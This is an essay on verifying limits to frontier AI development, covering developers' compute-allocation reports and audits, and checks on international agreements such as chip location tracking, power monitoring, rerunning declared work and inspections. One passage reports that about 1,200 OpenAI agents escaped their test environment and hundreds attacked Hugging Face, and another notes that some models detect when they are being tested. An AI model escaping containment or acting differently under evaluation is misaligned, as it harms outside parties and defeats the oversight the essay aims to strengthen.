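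Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the report in a developer's SB 53 safety framework, then moving it to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. The safety framework is a weak channel. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote an SB 53 compliance framework separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

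### The auditor's two questions

The fourth step is an independent audit. Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking whether visible compute is used as the developer claims and checking for compute the auditor can't see.

An auditor can answer the first question by reading code and logs, following the links between jobs and interviewing staff. This requires much more access than a normal visitor has. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, recommended auditors who could look around a company's systems as privileged employees can. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, keep no tamper-evident record of how they have been used. The auditor would therefore depend on logs made by the developer's own software. Technical tools for verifying workloads independently aren't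 ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026).

For the second question, the best evidence will probably come from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so their suppliers have separate records of the compute delivered, which an auditor could compare with the developer's log. Google and SpaceXAI own large fleets, so an auditor would have to rely more on purchase records, electricity meters and inspections. For Google, the auditor would also have to decide which parts of the company to include.

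Public estimates are only a rough check on a published total. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 extends from 28% below its central estimate to 25% above it. An outsider comparing that estimate with the published total would probably notice if half the chips were missing, but not if a tenth were.

Perfect classification of an incomplete log can still give a seriously wrong answer. Suppose a developer reports that 15% of its compute goes to capabilities research, but the log covers only 90% of its chips and the rest do nothing else. The true share is:

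0.9 × 15% + 10% = 23.5%

Dean and Larsen's diagram marks seven points where misreporting could occur. Broadly, a developer could leave compute out of the log, record false details, misclassify research, or do research on compute outside the company. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about the last two because neither requires a deliberate lie. Employees who know their company must stay below a cap may describe borderline projects in the most favorable way. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't misclassifying research or doing it on outside compute.

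Executives could still lie, and a group of employees could hide its work from them. Dean and Larsen expect a legally binding report to encourage more internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure it was true. That seems plausible, especially if a false report carried the same penalties as a false financial statement.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their four basic steps wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from auditing a real developer.

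Their one-sentence statement of the claim leaves unclear what the 6% is a percentage of. It could be the developer's total compute, the compute it reports for capabilities research, or the number of jobs it misclassifies. The first reading fits best because the reports divide up total compute, but the choice makes a big difference. The table assumes a fleet of one million H100e and a developer that reports using exactly 15% of it for capabilities research.

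| What the 6% measures | Compute in doubt | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 60,000 H100e | 21% |
| Reported capabilities compute | 9,000 H100e | 15.9% |
| Number of jobs | Unknown, because jobs vary so much in size | Unknown |

On the first reading, the developer could be using 40% more compute for capabilities research than the cap allows. The same error would matter much less in the example report for a developer today, where it would mean that capabilities research took between 58% and 70%. But the error would still be larger than the 4% reported for non-capabilities research, so readers couldn't be sure that the developer was doing any non-capabilities research.

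Two weeks is 1,209,600 seconds, so at 40% utilization the missing 60,000 H100e could perform:

60,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1,209,600 ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost three times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about a ninth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer that hid the same chips for 17 weeks and used them for nothing else could complete a run on the scale of Grok 4. The largest developers had more than a million H100e by the end of 2025. For OpenAI's estimated fleet at that date, a 6% error comes to 10²⁶ FLOP every two weeks.

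The error in a yearly total also depends on whether errors repeat from one report to the next. Honest, random mistakes would partly cancel. If each report were typically off by 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in either direction, the total for a year of 26 reports would typically be off by about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that hid that 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in every report would hide 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the year, about three times the estimate for Grok 4. An auditor worried about cheating should use the larger number.

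A 6% error would therefore be too large to rule out a secret training run, but small enough to show that a developer had cut research from 66% to 20% of its compute.

### Where safety research ends

The classification depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work, which even researchers find difficult. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents and also make the model a better programmer. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. They say the exact definition isn't very important as long as developers can't use the "non-capabilities" category for work that greatly improves capabilities.

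Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a fuller definition. They want restrictions on the activities it covers to slow AI progress, the definition to still work if companies relabel their projects, and experts to be able to apply it consistently. Counting everything a developer does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions, but they reject this because it would leave no compute for safety research or for customers, whose access to models spreads both power and information about what AI can do.

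Westover and Sheffield admit that the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

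This cautious rule discourages safety research that also makes models more useful. A developer near its cap would have a reason to choose safety projects that don't count against the cap, even if others would do more good. Some of the most valuable safety work may require the newest models and training methods, and that work is the most likely to count as capabilities research.

In August the AI Futures Project had proposed a way to avoid the problem. It thought regulators would find the line very hard to draw, partly because companies know much more than regulators do. Under its proposal, developers would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they would have to publish. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would pay for the work but share the benefits with its competitors.

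Publication would make the auditor's job easier but might make the research less relevant, because developers wouldn't want to use their best algorithms in experiments they had to publish. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested starting with a safety minimum of around 5% and letting auditors approve some redactions. The November proposals keep public reporting but rely much more on classification, so developers would have to reveal fewer secrets, though the results would depend more on the auditor's judgment.

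### Privacy and cost

A complete log would contain information about what millions of customers do. Many business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their messages. Dean and Larsen would exclude these transcripts from the log, so an auditor couldn't read them to check that the work was for customers. If such contracts covered half of the 19% in their example, an auditor couldn't check 9.5% of the fleet's compute this way.

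The auditor could still use the number of tokens and the size of the model to estimate roughly how much calculation a job should need. A job that used ten times as many chip-hours as the estimate implies would deserve a closer look. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems to help auditors read sensitive records, since the company could delete the AI's memory afterwards.

The reports themselves would probably cost the leading developers little. Anthropic already uses software to distribute jobs among chips from four suppliers, so it must have many of the necessary records. The more expensive parts would be classifying borderline work every two weeks and giving outsiders access without exposing trade secrets.

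A cap would slow AI progress much more than a report would. Cutting capabilities work from 66% of compute to 15% would reduce the compute it gets by a factor of 4.4. If ten times as much compute adds about 9 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, an estimate based on the Llama models, the cut would lower the best model's score by about 6 points, or five months of progress at the recent rate. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is longer, probably because less compute for experiments would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

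ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect, because each improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy or learn from American work. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

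Companies that agreed on a cap could also face legal trouble. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which American antitrust law may forbid. A company could publish a report on its own without such an agreement.

### Does the research share track the hazard?

A developer can devote a smaller share of its compute to research without doing less research. A developer with one million H100e that uses 64% of them for capabilities research is using 640,000. If its fleet grows to 3.2 million, it can cut the share to 20% and still use 640,000. OpenAI's estimated fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025, so this could happen within a year. The published report should therefore include total compute as well as percentages. Better algorithms would also let the developer achieve more with the same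 640,000.

The share of compute used for research also doesn't show what the research produces. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight, but a test of that size would barely affect the percentages in a report. A developer that used 80% of its compute to serve customers could be giving all of them access to a hazardous model. In biology, a relatively small model may matter more than a large chatbot.

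The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the pace of development is an imperfect proxy for risk. It also thinks a constant cap would gain most of its extra time too early, while models are still relatively weak. In principle, it would prefer that independent experts estimate each developer's risk and regulators set a maximum. That would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient method, which a compute cap doesn't do. But risk estimates depend on judgment, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks a compute share is easier to verify and would make corruption easier to catch.

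*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the division between training and inference, reveal little about whether a developer is following specific safety rules, and it calls for evidence about individual jobs. This objection is stronger against the published report than against the audit, because the public would see only the totals and a sample of projects, while Dean and Larsen's log records individual jobs.

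According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed measuring this result, instead of resources, to help pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Using it would avoid the need to classify research, but it would miss gains from post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. It would also give no warning of research that hadn't yet led to a new model.

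### The Institute for Progress's more cautious plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) agrees that the public needs more information but is less sure that anyone should slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues look for policies that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages, especially since governments might regulate badly.

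Some people who have called for preparation share those doubts. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers planning to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

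Fist and colleagues want more disclosure about five subjects:

- the science of general AI progress
- AI's ability to automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress toward automating its research
- how companies manage the risks of automation, and any incidents
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave

Fist and colleagues say companies should voluntarily publish information on the first three, and point out that OpenAI and Google used to publish much more about how they trained their models. They oppose legally requiring companies to disclose this scientific information. They want Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and model behavior, and to protect whistleblowers. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would also require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal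 use of their models.

Compute allocation isn't one of the five subjects, and a mandatory public report every two weeks would go beyond what Fist and colleagues recommend. But if pacing became necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer automation and wider use of existing AI. Without records much like those Dean and Larsen propose, a government could hardly tell whether companies had done this. Fist and colleagues say their preferred strategy will be impossible without preparation. Building and testing the records now would therefore fit their criteria, provided it was cheap and didn't commit anyone to a cap.

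### Outside evaluators in practice

Some companies are already bringing in people who could carry out the audits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to host embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company. Holland & Knight describes his plan as giving organizations such as METR continuing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it.

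Evaluators' access so far seems to fall short of those promises. By early December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing some form of embedded evaluation, and Amodei had included embedded evaluators in his legislative proposals. But thezvi judges that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator who can't see part of a company's systems could still test a model well, but would have trouble confirming that the company's compute log was complete.

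The two jobs also need different skills. METR mainly studies what models can do and whether they behave safely, while a compute auditor would spend much of the time comparing invoices, electricity records and job logs. A team with experience in both financial auditing and AI research would probably audit compute better than specialists in either field alone.

The auditor would also need more independence than METR had in its review of Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could edit the summary. Dean and Larsen want every report to list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. That list would be of little use if the developer could remove items from it.

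## Checking declarations between states that distrust each other

No court can make the United States or China open its records to a rival, the way a court can order a developer to open its records to an auditor. Two rival states could agree to limit AI development only if each could check the other's claims, while assuming that the other might use an intelligence service to cheat. No such agreement exists, so most of the evidence comes from technical proposals and the history of arms control.

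### The steps of an agreement

The proposals imply roughly the same sequence. Each state declares its chips and data centers, and someone tracks new chips as they leave the factory. Inspectors count the chips at declared sites, and instruments or auditors monitor what those chips do. Each state can also challenge the other about sites that seem to be missing from its declaration.

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
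|---|---|---|
| Declaration of chips and sites | What a state admits to having | Whether the list is complete |
| Tracking of new chips | Where newly made chips go | Chips sold earlier, or made in an unmonitored factory |
| Inspection of declared sites | That the declared chips are there that day | What the chips do; what exists elsewhere |
| Monitoring of use | That declared chips did the declared work | Work on undeclared chips; whether permitted work is safe |
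| Challenge of a suspect site | What is there when inspectors get in | Sites that nobody suspects; evidence removed earlier |

A declaration is useful even when it is false, because inspectors can compare it with other evidence. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had caught a false declaration but couldn't find out how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

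A false chip declaration would leave fewer traces, since today's GPUs keep no tamper-evident record of their past work. Inspectors would mostly have to compare the declaration with sales records, which are weakest for China. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled Nvidia chips, but the government may not know how many there are. The chips' owners probably wouldn't report them unless the agreement let owners keep them.

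The IAEA's work shows how open sources could fit into such a system. According to Scher, the agency systematically reviews published scientific literature. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) report that it also uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections. Open sources help the agency decide where to look and what to ask. Its inspectors can then visit the site, which someone compiling an open inventory usually can't do.

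The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member an unusually strong right to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Members may have lacked strong evidence, or feared an embarrassing failure or a retaliatory inspection. Whatever the reason, the convention's record doesn't show whether a challenge inspection would work against a state determined to hide something.

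Delays in inspection would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country keep inspectors out of a disputed site for up to 108 hours after they arrive. Chemical residues can survive that long, but a data center's operator could erase a model in minutes. Removing the chips would be harder, because inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

### Six layers of checks

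*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work produced the declared models and outputs, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They would also have to account for all the computing at known data centers and make sure nobody has enough hidden chips to break the rules.

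Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should be able to check declarations on its own if states fully develop it. One layer is on the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator while the chip is using it. With these features, a chip could keep a trustworthy log of its activity for confidential analysis. This layer could eventually have the smallest margin of error. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and states might have to replace chips with weak security. States could also use the same features to switch off a rival's chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

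Another layer uses network taps, separate devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sides could examine the devices before installing them. Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around each chip.

Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power, and inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing a site had done. A separate trusted cluster would rerun parts of the declared work to check that it was genuine. If the declared jobs were genuine and accounted for all the estimated computing, none would be left for a secret job. The sensors work with existing chips, but someone still has to build the trusted clusters and solve several technical problems.

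The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they may fail if a secret project employs only a few people, all of them loyal. Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between accounts, unless everyone involved lies convincingly. National intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, using informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations, but their findings are harder for third parties to verify, and the spying can increase hostility.

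Baker and colleagues describe the six verification layers as largely independent, which is probably too optimistic in some cases. The three technical layers all depend on trustworthy equipment, and the three personnel layers depend on the same small group of people. If each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers fail independently, all six miss it only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If the layers within each group always fail together, and the two groups fail independently, the chance rises to 25% (0.5²).

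Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they found, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They treat satellite images and other open sources only as a less robust supplement.

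### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more emphasis on physical access. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This would be intrusive, but it could begin immediately, without waiting for better chips.

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. Satellites can easily miss small sites, and new training methods may allow many small sites to work as one. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even sites with around 5,000 chips.

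One favored check is to limit how much data can enter and leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, while letting the chips communicate quickly with one another. The group can still serve customers, because an answer to a user's question takes up only a few kilobytes. But training one model across many groups normally requires them to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a full set of gradients in 16-bit numbers is 810 gigabytes, which would take about a week to send at 10 megabits per second.

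Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips is attractive because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But developers can compress the data sent between groups, and each group can still train a model alone. A group of 128 GB200 chips running at 40% utilization for 90 days could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the lowest compute limit in some proposed agreements.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are secure processors placed beside AI chips. These processors could save copies of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They still thought states could verify many agreements soon, given enough political will,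 because giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology.

Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by the cooperation each requires. A state can use satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without a rival's consent. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers need the host's permission. Automatic location tracking and activity reports need agreements with the companies that make the chips.

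That grouping helps in deciding what to do before a treaty exists. States have decades of experience with many of the unilateral methods, but the chip-based ones need more research, and nobody knows how well they would work. Inspecting a data center would probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips kept activity logs.

Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade each unilateral method. A state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. It could avoid customs records by making its own chips. Wasil and colleagues expect one method to catch what another misses, but an underground data center at a power plant, with domestically made chips and a small staff, would weaken four of the five unilateral methods.

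### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

Several proposals would track chips by measuring how long they take to reply to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

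Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request, the chip can be at most 150 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the likely limit is closer to 100 km. A cheater can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy.

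Published estimates of the accuracy of location verification differ partly because some describe the best case and others the median. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish Colossus 1 from Colossus 2, since both are in Memphis.

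The equipment for verifying chips' locations would be cheap compared with the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. According to the article, the chips can already communicate, so Nvidia would only need to update their firmware, the software built into the hardware.

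The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary server in Malaysia, which would answer the messages while the chip worked elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

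Nvidia already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll their chips in it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. It gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties.

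Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs by the company's own count, which no outsider has checked. 100,000 is less than 1.5% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that software on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Cryptographic proof of the hardware's identity is available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that users don't have to share their location with Nvidia or the US government by default. During an audit, they would use the tool to show American officials where their chips are.

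Fleet Intelligence may make smuggling harder, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty. China has little reason to trust records on an American company's servers, and the requirement leaves out neoclouds in the United States. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it. New US rules on remote access, in force since November 19, are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries.

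### Checking what the chips do

A chip's power use can indicate what kind of work it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results together, so their power demand tends to rise and fall in a regular pattern. Serving many unrelated users usually produces a less regular pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea on the electric current supplied to Nvidia H200 GPUs. The accompanying data cover training, inference and non-AI work, including periods of training hidden inside work declared as serving.

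Those hidden periods matter most for a treaty, because a cheating state would disguise its training. Software that has learned to recognize ordinary training might fail when the operator deliberately changes the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to identify training from measurements such as power if a state is determined to hide it, but more feasible if inspectors can briefly see the code and collect correctly labeled examples.

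*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap, called a "Secure Gateway Device", that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could check it later. The design is schematic and doesn't cover how to judge whether declared work complies with the rules. The tap could stop an operator from inventing a false record afterwards, but inspectors would still need a way to test the operator's explanation of the traffic.

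One way to check a declaration is to rerun part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that a customer could use to check a company's training or inference. The company divides the job into blocks and, at each boundary, records a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data change). The verifier reruns selected blocks in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so the verifier accepts results within a small tolerance.

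Each block depends only on the data at its boundaries, so a verifier can test many blocks at once without repeating the whole run. The verifier should choose blocks at random after the company has recorded the hashes. If 1% of the blocks are then false, testing 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false block. If 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also design code and data to pass a partial rerun, and tests for this don't yet exist.

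A perfect rerun shows only that the declared work took place. To rule out undeclared work on the same chips, inspectors need a reliable estimate of all the computing at the site. Even a 5% error at a site with 100,000 H100e could hide a 90-day training run larger than GPT-4's, assuming 40% utilization.

An operator could free more chip time for undeclared work by understating its efficiency. If it declared 30% utilization for a job that reached 40%, the job would need only three-quarters of the declared chip time. Inspectors would therefore have to know how efficiently the job could run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

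Cryptography could reduce the need for a trusted computer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for proofs so that they are practical for large models. It compares its method with SNARKs, which are short mathematical proofs that a computer did a calculation correctly. The paper covers only inference, so states would still need another way to verify training.

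The field is growing but very young. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on an early workshop, called AI verification an "orphaned problem" that influential people had noticed but not addressed. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summary. The 2026 papers describe designs, protocols and experiments, but no system that has survived a state's attempt to cheat it.

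### Restrictions on research

A limit on chips or training runs would not stop people from improving algorithms. In a June 2026 paper, Scher therefore examines how states could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, but he does not decide what the ban should cover. He lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve target declared organizations, five monitor the use of declared chips, and three are meant to prevent knowledge or models from spreading. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

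Small experiments escape physical detection because they need little equipment. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about two days at 40% utilization. Those chips would draw around 12 kW, slightly more than a typical home charger for an electric car. They need no special building, substation, or anything else a satellite could see.

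Scher's most promising answer is to look for a forbidden discovery when someone tries to use it. Testing the discovery at scale would take a large cluster, and in most proposed agreements inspectors would monitor all the largest ones. Inspectors could review the training code there for new methods. A group that had made a forbidden discovery would have to risk exposing it or do without the largest clusters. This check can't stop a group from using the discovery on secret chips.

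Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvement. If compute and research are both restricted, a sudden jump in ability suggests a violation. But researchers can't yet predict well how these inputs affect a model's abilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher regards an unexpected result as grounds for investigation, not proof of a violation.

Influencing researchers may be easier than detecting small experiments. Scher informally estimates that a credible criminal ban would reduce effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. At the upper end, a field of 30,000 people would still have the equivalent of 3,000 researchers, but they would be scattered and cut off from the largest clusters.

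Scher gives precedents for getting inside information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to someone exposing a secret government project.

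Scher thinks whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering are straightforward to implement, but that monitoring how chips are used needs significant research. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban. The hardest case is a secret data center where AI systems do most of the work.

### What an inspection gives away

Inspections can also help an enemy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to detect cheating but not so much that it endangers either state's security. When no level of transparency meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars, and Iraq after the Gulf War.

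Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to the press that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraqi weapons sites. A government that expected war could reasonably worry about what such inspectors would learn, even if it had no forbidden weapons.

An inspector at an AI data center might learn a developer's algorithms, copy its model or see its customers' data. A visit could also reveal which substation or cooling plant an attacker could destroy to shut down the whole site. Outsiders have already located many of the largest American data centers but only a small part of China's computing power, so Washington would probably learn much more than Beijing from a full list of sites.

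One proposed answer is to reveal only the approximate location of chips. Scher and Thiergart count this imprecision as an advantage of checking location by signal delay. An error of 20 miles makes the result less useful for choosing a target, but it also lets a state move chips to another building nearby without changing the result.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states protect sensitive information during a challenge inspection through "managed access". The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. This can work at a chemical plant because inspectors can take samples, but at a data center the evidence they need may be on the logged-off computers.

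Better tools could let inspectors check a calculation without seeing its contents. Without such tools, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, someone standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations. Confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips already allows limited checks of work that isn't very sensitive. Checking extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data center security and verification equipment. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investments made now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

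With these tools, the host still has to trust the device not to leak its secrets, and the inspector still has to trust it not to approve false work. Nuclear researchers faced the same difficulty when they designed instruments to confirm that a warhead was real without revealing its design. One partial solution is to build many identical devices and let each side choose some at random to take apart before using the rest. Simple sensors are much easier to check this way than modern GPUs, which is a good reason to prefer separate devices to features inside the chips.

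Even if calculations are kept secret, inspectors who count chips in person will learn where the buildings are. This conflict between verification and secrecy is mild for large sites that are already public, but harder to resolve for secret military ones. Its severity also depends on the rule being verified. Counting chips reveals less about a developer's methods than reviewing its research does, so states may be able to verify a limit on compute before they can accept the checks needed for a research ban.

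### Where governments stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not announced a system for checking each other's chips. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could build some trust, but it doesn't require either state to declare its computing power.

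American legislation on tracking chips aims to enforce export controls. At the end of November, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require this verification before companies export covered chips or transfer them within a foreign country. The committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted several methods, including signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits and, under some conditions, certification by a US company that all its chips are accounted for.

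*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) attributes support for the idea largely to concern about smuggling. A law that reduced smuggling would make future Chinese declarations easier to check, because more of the country's chips would appear in sales records.

But China already sees such tracking as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location-tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The published versions of the bill concern chips sent abroad, so Beijing would learn nothing from them about chips in the United States. A treaty would have to give each state comparable information about the other.
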